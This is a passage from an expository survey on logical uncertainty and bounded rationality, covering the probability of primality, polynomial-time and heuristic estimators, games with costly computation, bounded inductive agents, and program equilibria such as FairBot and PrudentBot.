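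Suppose someone picks a whole number near 10^100 at random, shows it to her, and asks her to bet on whether it is prime. The rule used above for twin primes gives about one prime in 230 numbers of this size, because ln(10^100) is about 230.

| What she has worked out | Probability that the number is prime |
|---|---|
| Only its approximate size | 0.43% |
| It is odd | 0.87% |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | 1.30% |
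| It is also not divisible by 5 | 1.63% |

Half of all numbers are even, and no large even number is prime. Removing the even numbers leaves the same primes among half as many numbers, so the probability that the number is prime doubles. Removing the multiples of 3 leaves two-thirds of the rest and multiplies the probability by 3/2, and removing the multiples of 5 multiplies it by 5/4. If the number also had no other prime factor below 100, the probability would be about 3.6%.

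A logically omniscient agent would have a credence of 0 or 1 throughout. But each figure in the table is the correct frequency for someone who has done only that much work. If she checked only whether such numbers were odd, about 0.87% of the odd ones would be prime, so over many bets 0.87 cents would be a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if an odd number is prime. Someone who had also divided by 3 could profit from her by buying bets on the numbers not divisible by 3 and selling bets on those that are.

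Her credences are also consistent with each other. Before she divides an odd number by 3, it has a 2/3 chance of passing, which would raise her credence to 1.30%, and a 1/3 chance of failing, which would lower it to 0. The weighted average of these is 0.87%, her current credence.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) describes a bet of this kind. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. It is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the same method gives it about a 22% chance of being prime (nearer 24% without intermediate rounding). At 22%, a $1 bet that it is prime gains $1.42 on average, so accepting is sensible, even though the bet loses because 7614829 is 271 × 28,099.

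### Coherence within a limited set of sentences

In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman proposed requiring coherence only within a limited set of sentences, connected by a limited set of inferences. Suppose a person's set contains "7614829 is prime" and "7614829 is divisible by 3", along with the rule that the two exclude each other. Her credences in them must add up to at most 1. But if "271 × 28099 = 7614829" is not in the set, she can't show that the number is composite using the permitted inferences, and she may have a credence of 0.24 that it is prime. Once she adds the equation and checks it, that credence must be 0.

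This keeps obvious steps from adding up to omniscience, because she need not follow a proof that passes through sentences outside her set. But she still has to draw every permitted inference within the set. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, object that a person's actual reasoning need not follow any such boundary, and that the proposal has no theory of decision to show how she should use her credences. Many different credences are also coherent within a small set, so coherence does not explain why 0.24 is better than 0.9.

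### Measuring how incoherent a person is

Seidenfeld and colleagues keep the standard axioms, accept that anyone who is uncertain about mathematics is incoherent, and measure the degree of incoherence. Rounding coherent credences to either ten or two decimal places can make them incoherent, but rounding to two seems worse.

Their measure divides a person's guaranteed loss by the amount at stake. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race, and someone's credences in the three are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. She pays a total of $1.50 for three bets, one on each horse, that each return $1 if that horse wins. Exactly one bet will win, so she is certain to lose $0.50. The most she could lose on the three bets taken separately is $1.50, so her rate of loss is 1/3.

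This version works badly for a single mathematical claim. The student who sells a $1 bet on Peirce's law for $0.70 is certain to lose $0.30, which is also the most she can lose, so her rate is 1, and it would still be 1 if her credence were 0.999. For such cases, Seidenfeld and colleagues instead divide the sure loss by the size of the bet. The degree of incoherence is then the distance between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 0.30 for the student and would be 0.001 at a credence of 0.999.

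They apply this to Savage's problem, using the example of a statistician who knows that π begins 3.14159 but does not know that the next digit is 2. If she draws a square inside a circle with its corners on the edge, a random point in the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π.

1. She treats this probability as unknown and starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
2. A computer draws random points, and she updates on each by Bayes's theorem.
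3. After 10^16 points, a fraction of 0.63661977236 have landed in the square.
4. She is now more than 99.9% sure that the probability lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The whole of this range requires the sixth decimal digit of π to be 2.

Her starting credences are incoherent, because the probability is a mathematical constant that follows from what she knows. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if she updates by Bayes's theorem, she will still almost certainly approach the right value, and her degree of incoherence will shrink to 0. She could stay coherent if an assistant, whom Good called a Statistician's Stooge, told her how many points landed in some region but not that the region is the square. But Seidenfeld and colleagues doubt that anyone could specify in general which facts the assistant should hide.

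Their result shows that incoherent people can learn from computation by ordinary methods. It is less useful for judging a credence before the computation is finished, because measuring the credence's distance from the truth requires knowing the truth. The measure also gives a lucky guess a perfect score, as with Smithies's list of theorems.

### Scoring a method on many problems

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argues that a theory of uncertainty about mathematics has to consider whole classes of questions, since the best answer to any single question is the truth. For example, a program that always prints "0" happens to give the right answer when asked whether 7614829 is prime, but it is useless as a general test for primes.

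MacFie points out that judging a method by its worst result leads to a trivial answer. If the score is squared error, a method that gives a prime number a 0.24 probability of being prime has an error of 0.58 on it. Answering 0.5 every time gives an error of only 0.25, so it is the best method by this standard unless some method can solve the problem exactly.

The alternative is to average over a probability distribution of problems. These are the average squared errors for numbers near 7.6 million, if each is equally likely to come up:

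| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always answer 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answer 0.063, the proportion of primes | 0.059 |
| Answer 0 if the number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 0.24 otherwise | 0.048 |
| Test fully whether the number is prime | 0 |

MacFie fixes a limit on computation and prefers the method with the lowest average error within that limit. A full test is best if there is time for one. If there is time only for three short divisions, the third method is better than the two above it.

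Kosoy develops the mathematics in detail (Alexander Appel is co-author of a later version). Let t(x) be 1 if the answer to problem x is yes and 0 if it is no. A program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

average of (P(x) − t(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − t(x))² + ε

where ε becomes negligible as the problems get larger. The competitors all face the same kind of limit on their running time, so P does not have to match an omniscient agent.

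Such estimators behave much like probabilities. They are calibrated under certain conditions. Their estimates can be added if two answers exclude each other, and multiplied if knowing one answer would not help a fast program estimate the other.

Kosoy's theory can also justify being undecided. Cryptographers believe that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If so, there are yes-or-no questions for which a constant estimate of 0.5 is optimal, in the sense that no fast program can do noticeably better, even though every answer is fixed.

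Proving that an estimator is optimal is usually hard, because the proof has to rule out every better one. Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator exists for a broad class of problems, those where a program can efficiently generate examples together with roughly correct answers. For example, anyone can choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask for a digit of the smaller one. The person who set the problem knows the answer, but a solver has to factor the product. The estimator generates many such examples, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the program with the smallest error.

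This guarantee comes closer than logical induction's to covering a fixed amount of computation, but it still doesn't apply to a particular day, because a negligible ε may be large for problems of the size somebody actually faces. MacFie's fixed limit avoids this problem but assumes an analyst who can work out which method is best, however long that takes.

### How much depends on the choice of problems

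The 24% figure for the licence plate assumes that every number of about that size was equally likely. Suppose instead that the friend took the number from a list containing equally many primes and products of two primes above 100. The probability is then 50%, and dividing by 2, 3 and 5 does not change it, because no number on the list is divisible by any of them. The same number and the same amount of computation can therefore give different probabilities, depending on how the number was chosen.

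Licence plates have an obvious distribution to use, but a famous conjecture does not. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted in 1993 that papers might one day announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability greater than 0.99999. MacFie replies that such a figure would be partly subjective, because somebody has to choose which class of questions the conjecture belongs to, and a method can always have the answer to a single question built in.

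Both approaches also avoid questions that might never be settled. Kosoy contrasts the licence plate, where a direct test settles the bet in a known time, with the claim that no odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody knows how long a bet on that claim would take to settle, or whether it could ever be settled. MacFie considers only problems that some algorithm can decide.

### Estimates that respond to arguments

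Mathematicians nevertheless have opinions about individual conjectures and can give reasons for them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to formalise this kind of reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at its value. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof, a heuristic estimator always returns a number and revises it as it receives more arguments.

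Until an argument connects A and B, the estimate for "A and B" is the estimate for A multiplied by the estimate for B, as in the twin-prime calculation. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence and use it to estimate how likely a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ is to have a solution in positive whole numbers.

Take a = 6, with b no larger than 6. The sum is one of the 1,296 numbers from 1,297 to 2,592. Six of these have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, and only one, 7⁴ = 2,401, is a fourth power. If the two properties are unrelated, the chance that 2,401 is among the six is 6/1,296, or about 0.5%. Repeating this for every value of a, and treating the results as independent, gives a total of 2.8%. Further arguments then change the estimate:

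| Argument | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct checking finds no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| If a and b share a factor, dividing by it gives a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking more small cases soon reduces the estimate to about 0.01%. Fermat had proved centuries earlier that there is no solution.

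The method does much worse with cubes. It gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution and predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million, but there are none. The solutions for different values of a are not independent, because any one solution would generate infinitely many others, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. Once someone points this out, the estimate falls from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues accept that their probabilities measure only how surprising a coincidence would be, not the chance that a new argument will overturn the estimate. Someone deciding how much to bet needs to allow for both.

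A logical inductor could eventually learn to trust arguments of this kind from their track record, but it would not recognise a good one on first seeing it. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that does, with these properties:

- **Constants and sums.** The estimate for a plain number is that number, and the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- **Respect for proofs.** Given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0, whatever other arguments are supplied.
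- **Indifference to presentation.** Irrelevant arguments, repetition and changes of order make no difference.
- **Independence by default.** The estimate for a product is the product of the estimates unless an argument connects the two quantities.

They knew of no estimator with all of these properties. The requirements are far weaker than omniscience, since an estimator must give 2 for the expression "2" but need not give 4 for "2 × 2" until it receives an argument. A valid argument also need not improve the estimate. Suppose three unknown quantities are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is 1 raises the estimate to 1, which is further from the true sum if the other two are −1. Someone who chooses which arguments to supply can therefore bias the estimate.

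*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Consider the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. With no further information, the estimator assigns each digit 4.5, so its estimate of the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true value, 78. Before seeing any proof, the estimator should put the expected value of every later estimate at 90, just as the person testing for primes expected her credence to stay at 0.87% on average.

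An estimator could satisfy this rule trivially by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. The paper therefore also considers requiring the errors to average 0 over a distribution of expressions, which brings back the problem of choosing a distribution. Even then, for one simple-looking class of problems, computing a linear estimator that meets the requirement exactly is at least as hard as counting the assignments that make a logical formula true.

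### Estimates for random neural networks

ARC has recently tested the idea on neural networks. The simplest kind of network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and then applies a simple function to each result. Researchers usually estimate a network's average output by sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs. In 2025, Eric Neyman and colleagues at ARC conjectured that analyzing a network's structure can always do at least as well as any other method, including sampling, if the analyst also knows how the weights were chosen. If the conjecture is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

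*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) confirms a small part of this for networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the averages of the inputs and the correlations between them, and works out how each layer changes these, without ever running the network on an input. Versions that use more computation also track relations among three or four numbers at a time. Every version ignores relations among more numbers than it tracks, which extends the presumption of independence to many quantities at once.

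Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough permitted error, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of values in each layer). The proof covers only certain simple functions between layers, but the algorithm also did well in experiments with a more common one. In networks 256 values wide with two hidden layers (layers between input and output), the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the versions that used the most computation did worse than sampling.

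The advantage is largest for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event, so sampling would give an estimate of 0.

These guarantees, like Kosoy's, are averages over a known distribution, here one in which the weights are drawn independently at random. Training gives the weights a structure that the algorithm does not account for. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They expect that an estimator for trained networks would need information about how training produced the weights. They also do not know whether analysis can match sampling in very deep networks, even when the weights are random.

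## How should agents decide when thinking is limited or costly?

Someone who has worked out that a number has a 24% chance of being prime still has to decide whether to bet now or keep testing possible divisors. Her choice raises Savage's question of whether the theory can allow for the cost of thinking without paradox.

Suppose the prize for naming a remote digit of pi is $1, so a guess is worth $0.10 on average. If computing the digit costs $0.50, a person who computes it gains $0.50, which is better than guessing. If computing costs $2, she loses $1 and would do better to guess. Ordinary expected utility theory gives both results without paradox, as long as computing is one of her options and she knows its price.

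### Thinking about how long to think

Now suppose she does not know the price, and thinks $0.50 and $2 are equally likely. If she commits to computing the digit, she expects to lose $0.25, so guessing is better. But if she could find out the price first, she would compute the digit at $0.50, for a net gain of $0.50, and guess at $2, for an expected gain of $0.10. This plan is worth $0.30 on average, which is $0.20 more than guessing without knowing the price, so working out the price is worthwhile if it costs less than $0.20.

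She may not know how much that costs either, in which case she has to decide whether to find out, and so on without end. This reasoning also leaves out the cost of the sums she has just done.

Good used the name "Type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while allowing for the cost of theorising. Type I rationality ignores this cost. But applying the Type II rule is itself theorising, so an agent that tried to allow for every such cost would never act, and one that stops somewhere must choose the stopping point in some other way. Stopping early may do little harm. In the example, knowing the digit is worth $0.90 more than guessing, but knowing the price of computing it is worth only $0.20, so a person who relies on habit for the question about price cannot lose much. The stakes are not guaranteed to shrink like this in every case.

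An agent can choose among actions, among procedures for choosing actions, among procedures for choosing those procedures, and so on. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman showed that a theorist can write down this whole regress. He constructed a set of options so large that another level adds nothing, because every way of choosing from the set already corresponds to an option in it. Game theorists use a similar construction for players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. An economist can then ask which option from Lipman's set is best from the agent's point of view, so the regress does not make the theory incoherent. But this does not help the agent, who would have to solve a problem with infinitely many levels without using any time or effort.

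In a 1999 paper, Lipman started from an agent's preferences instead. A person might pay more for a bet on "the number is 8,633" than for one on "the number is 89 × 97". A logically omniscient person would pay the same for both. Lipman gave conditions under which someone with such preferences acts as if she were maximising expected utility over a set of worlds, some of them logically impossible. This is the counterpart, for choice, of Hintikka's impossible worlds. It lets an economist describe her mistakes in terms of the usual probabilities and utilities, but does not determine how much thinking she should do.

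### Players who pay for computation

Economists and computer scientists have also studied games in which thinking is limited or reduces a player's payoff. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes two traditions. Ariel Rubinstein's, from 1986, deducts from players' payoffs for the computation they use. Abraham Neyman's, from 1985, limits how much computation players can do but deducts nothing for it.

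Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) generalises Rubinstein's approach. Each player chooses a computer program, called a machine, that determines the player's move. The modeller assigns every machine a cost on every input, which might reflect its running time, memory use or code length. A player's payoff depends on the moves and on these costs.

Their main example is a game for one player, who sees a random odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2 and a wrong one loses $1,000, but the player can also play safe and take $1. In ordinary game theory, the only rational strategy is to work out the right answer, however long the number is. Suppose instead that the number is slightly more than 2^100 and that any machine able to test it costs $2 to run:

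| Machine | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Tests the number and answers correctly | $2 − $2 = $0 |
| Always answers "composite" | About −$27 |
| Always plays safe | $1 |

About 2.9% of odd numbers this size are prime, which is enough to make "composite" a very bad bet. Halpern and Pass expect most people to play safe when the number is long. But primes become rarer as numbers grow, and above roughly 2,900 binary digits, a player who always answers "composite" without testing the number earns more on average than the $1 for playing safe.

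The example also shows why we have to judge a machine on more than one problem. If the number is prime, the best machine for that number always prints "prime". It does no computation and is right about this number, like MacFie's program that always prints "0". In an ordinary game, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each piece of private information the player might receive. Halpern and Pass show that this need not be true when computation lowers the player's utility.

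Rock-paper-scissors can also lose its equilibrium when computation reduces the players' payoffs. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and in the usual equilibrium both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose using a machine that always makes the same move reduces a player's payoff by 1, and using one that randomises reduces it by 2.

1. Whatever one player does, the other has a fixed move that does at least as well as randomising, before costs. For example, if one player is most likely to play rock, the other can always play paper.
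2. The fixed move is also cheaper, so neither player randomises in equilibrium.
3. If both players make fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.
4. No pair of machines is therefore an equilibrium.

Making the first 10,000 steps free does not restore the equilibrium. A machine that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times can produce only probabilities such as 1/4 or 3/8, never exactly 1/3. It can come very close, though, so in some pairs of machines neither player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching. Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium always exists if randomising is free and the game meets some other conditions, such as computable payoffs.

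Costs can also explain behaviour that seems irrational in the standard theory. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma for exactly 50 rounds. They each get 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, and if only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets −5. By backward induction, both should always defect. Now suppose each round is worth 10% less than the one before, and using any memory reduces a player's total payoff by 0.02. Tit-for-tat needs no memory, because each player sees the other's last move. If memory were free, the best reply to tit-for-tat would be to cooperate for 49 rounds and defect in the last. Defecting then gains 2, worth only about 0.01 after discounting, which is less than the 0.02 lost by keeping track of the round. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat.

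Halpern and Pass concede that a modeller can make any computable strategies optimal by choosing suitable costs. Such explanations are therefore only as good as the independent evidence for the costs. To test whether remembering the round has a cost for players, they suggest showing players a counter of the remaining rounds. If players then defect more near the end, it probably does.

The framework also does not remove the regress, because it assigns no cost to working out which machine is best. Halpern and Pass say that this suits players with enough experience to know how all the machines behave. A modeller can add a cost for finding a particular machine, but the player must still compare all the machines, with those costs included, and the comparison itself has no cost. The players therefore remain omniscient about their choice of machine, even if the machine they choose does very little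 computation.

### Is an unfinished computation like a coin toss?

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) apply the same approach to a single person who is unsure what a machine will do. She assigns a probability to each state in a set. Each state specifies what every machine outputs on every input and how long the machine takes. Some states are impossible, such as one in which a composite number counts as prime.

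This lets Halpern and Pass put a value on information that only makes a computation easier. Suppose a safe contains a secret number from 1 to 1,000, and learning it is worth $1 million. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 does not change anyone's probabilities for the secret, so it seems to be worth nothing on the usual definition of the value of information. But it reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, which people would pay for. Pettigrew uses the value of information to decide when someone ought to reason, and Halpern and Pass show that it can also apply to a hint about how to reason.

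Andrew Critch and David Krueger criticise this kind of model in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), arguing that past models of bounded reasoners tend to confuse uncertainty with randomness. They quote Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who admitted in *Do the Right Thing* (1991) that they treated computations "as if they were stochastic experiments, even when their outcomes are completely deterministic". Russell and Wefald added that their results had only "a heuristic basis" without satisfactory axioms for agents with limited computation.

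Unlike a second coin toss, a second run of the same program on the same input gives the same result as the first. Anyone who treated Yudkowsky's two calculators as separate coin tosses would therefore accept bad bets on whether their displays match. Halpern and Pass's model for a single person does not require this mistake, because in each state a machine has only one output on a given input. The probabilities represent the person's doubt about which state is actual, just as a credence of 0.1 that a digit of pi has a particular value represents doubt about a fixed fact.

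Critch and Krueger are more convincing when they say that we can't expect estimates made with limited computing power to obey the laws of probability. Halpern and Pass use impossible states to represent a person whose estimates break these laws, but they give no rule for how much weight each state should have, or how the weights should change when a computation is half finished. Their model explains what she should do with her estimates, but not where they come from. Critch and Krueger think logical induction makes some progress on this problem, though they note that it gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

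### Promises that an agent can test

Logical induction is not by itself a theory of choice. Oesterheld and colleagues report that choosing the option with the highest expected value according to a logical inductor's prices fails, because it requires sensible expectations about options the agent never takes. In their own theory of bounded inductive rationality, they don't use such expectations and instead judge agents by the rewards they actually receive over an endless series of decisions.

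In every round, the agent sees a list of options, chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also gives an estimate of the reward in advance.

A hypothesis is a program that, in every round, outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. For example, it might output the first option on the list and a promised reward of 0.7. The agent tests a hypothesis in a given round by taking its recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over all its tests, of the actual reward minus the promised reward. If the promised reward is 0.7 in each of ten tests and the actual reward averages 0.5, the record is −2.

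A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions for a given set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can run within some time limit:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it so often, and with such bad results, that its record falls without limit.

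Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, but it ignores reliable hypotheses that promise more. If it always estimates 1, it has nothing to test, because no hypothesis can promise more than 1, but its rewards will usually be lower than its estimates. To meet both conditions, an agent must set high estimates whenever a reliable hypothesis promises a high reward, and then earn what it estimates.

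Suppose that in round t, the agent can bet on the binary digit of pi in place 2^t. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The agent can instead take a guaranteed payment, which alternates between 0.6 and 0.3 from round to round. By round 100, the place number has 31 decimal digits, so the agent cannot feasibly compute the digit of pi in that place. Suppose also that nothing the agent can compute predicts these digits better than chance.

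1. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed amount and promises exactly that. Its record stays at 0, so the agent can estimate less than the fixed amount in only finitely many rounds.
2. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 in every round.
3. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the agent's estimates approach at least 0.6 in the rounds with the higher fixed amount and 0.5 in the others.
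4. The agent must not overestimate, so its average reward has to approach at least 0.55.

An agent that always takes the fixed amount earns 0.45 on average, and one that always bets earns 0.5. To reach 0.55, the agent must take 0.6 when it is available and bet otherwise, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A logically omniscient agent would earn more by computing every digit, but no agent with these limits could.

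The same reasoning resolves the adversarial offer, in which the option the agent rejects always seems better. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises 1/2 is always right, so the agent must average at least 1/2. The risky option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the safe one in nearly every round. If another hypothesis recommends the risky option and promises 1, its record falls by 1 with every test, and the agent may reject it.

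Many other theories of learning require the agent to have little regret, meaning that no fixed choice would have earned much more overall. No deterministic agent can satisfy this requirement here, because it seems to miss out on 1/2 in every round, whichever option it takes. An agent can satisfy it by choosing at random, if its random choices cannot be predicted. Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require low regret, since reducing regret can mean earning less.

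Savage's bet fits the theory too. Suppose that in every round, the agent can guess a new digit for a prize of 1, or pay 0.5 to a service that computes the digit. A hypothesis that recommends the service and promises a net reward of 0.5 is always right. Guessing earns about 0.1 on average, so the agent must learn to pay. The agent can compare the records of hypotheses that use different amounts of computing time, so it doesn't have to work out in advance whether thinking is worthwhile. This avoids the regress, but only for an agent that faces the same kind of decision many times.

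### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, or its whole balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that predicts too much reward therefore runs out of money, while one that doesn't can keep bidding.

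A new hypothesis needs money to make its first bid, so the agent also gives every hypothesis a small allowance. For example, hypothesis i might get 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over time, so the agent never rules it out permanently, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards 0. No account can go below zero, so the agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by at most the sum of the allowances. That sum is about 12 after 1,000 rounds, so the average overestimate is at most about 0.012 per round.

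The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and no design could avoid this. If the agent had only as much time as its hypotheses, one of them could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent doesn't take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, so it could not justify rejecting it.

### What two such agents can learn to do together

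When two of these agents play the same game against each other in every round, many outcomes are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with what game theorists call a folk theorem. Each player has a guaranteed minimum, which is the highest payoff she can guarantee with a fixed move. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their minimum, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents plays arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, if the agents consider at least the simplest hypotheses, neither can end up with less than her minimum on average.

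In the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1 and a lone defector gets 3, the minimum is 1. The agents can therefore learn to cooperate, although each cares only about the current round's reward. In one such pair, both agents cooperate and estimate a reward of 2, except in rare rounds when one of them tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises more than 2. The other agent also defects in those rounds, so the test yields only 1. This worsens the hypothesis's record, and the agent can justifiably keep cooperating.

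This result is encouraging for cooperation but makes the theory a poor predictor of what players will do. Two other agents that meet the same conditions can defect 99% of the time and cooperate the rest, earning only 1.01 each. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether agents of this kind tend towards a Nash or correlated equilibrium.

### Why the theory says little about a single decision

The conditions concern only the long run. An agent may choose foolishly for a million rounds and still satisfy them, so they cannot show that a particular choice was irrational. Logical induction has the same weakness. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must learn to treat remote digits of pi as even bets and may start with quite different odds. They also say that no theory could show how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on a given problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's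 conjecture.

Liu's results on how hard it is to interpret signals support this caution. The difficulty remains even when only two signals are possible, so it does not come just from having many signals.

The theory's reliance on repeated decisions also limits which questions it covers. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* points out that, in the examples of Halpern and of Oesterheld, the game must pay out at a fixed time, so it can depend only on logical questions that a computation can settle by then. The twin prime conjecture may never be settled this way. A logical inductor can still assign a probability to the conjecture, but an agent that learns from rewards has no reward to learn from.

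Testing can also be dangerous. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to take the action the hypothesis recommends, and it may have to do this infinitely often for hypotheses that predict a higher reward than the agent does. Testing is harmless for small bets on pi but not for choices that could destroy the agent. The theory does not protect against such choices because it counts only the reward in the present round.

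Russell and his colleagues developed a different approach, called bounded optimality, which does apply to agents that act only once. The aim is to find the program that would do best on a given computer in a given environment. This standard is clear, but the designer now has to find the program instead of the agent, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that this is generally hard. None of these proposals achieves what MacFie describes as a larger goal, a complete decision theory with computational costs that would generalise both his own work and ordinary Bayesian theory.

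### Programs that read each other

Players who choose machines could also let those machines read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs a move.

In the same prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz proved that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria in this way. But the method is fragile. If one player adds a blank line, both programs defect, even though they follow the same rule.

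Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a less fragile method in 2014, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a version of FairBot, written in different programming languages. Each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, and both cooperate because of Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the sentence "both programs cooperate".

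1. Suppose P is provable. Ann's program can then find a proof that Bob's cooperates, so it cooperates.
2. Bob's program likewise finds a proof that Ann's cooperates, so it cooperates too.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The proof system can establish this itself by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Here, the theorem that led an agent to take $5 instead of $10 gives both players their best joint outcome. Neither program has to simulate the other, so they avoid an endless loop of simulations. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

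FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 3 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

These results originally assumed unlimited searches for proofs, which no real program can carry out. In 2016, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that versions of FairBot with limited searches still cooperate if their limits are high enough. The programs do not need to be logically omniscient as long as they can find a proof that the other will cooperate.

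Oesterheld found a simpler method in 2019 that needs no proofs. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but the chain has a 5% chance of ending at every step and contains 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates and the others copy it. A player who submits a program that always defects gets 3 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.10, which is less than the 2 she would get by submitting Oesterheld's program.

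Simulation is easier to put into practice than a search for proofs, but Oesterheld's original program does not work in general for three or more players. In 2024, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the method and proved that simulation can support a full range of equilibria like Tennenholtz's if the programs share a source of random numbers, but not otherwise.

All of these methods require each player to trust that the code she reads is the code that will run. The players also choose which programs to submit, and the definition of equilibrium assumes that they can compare every alternative. As in Halpern and Pass's games, only the programs have limited reasoning, and the players who choose them are still treated as omniscient.
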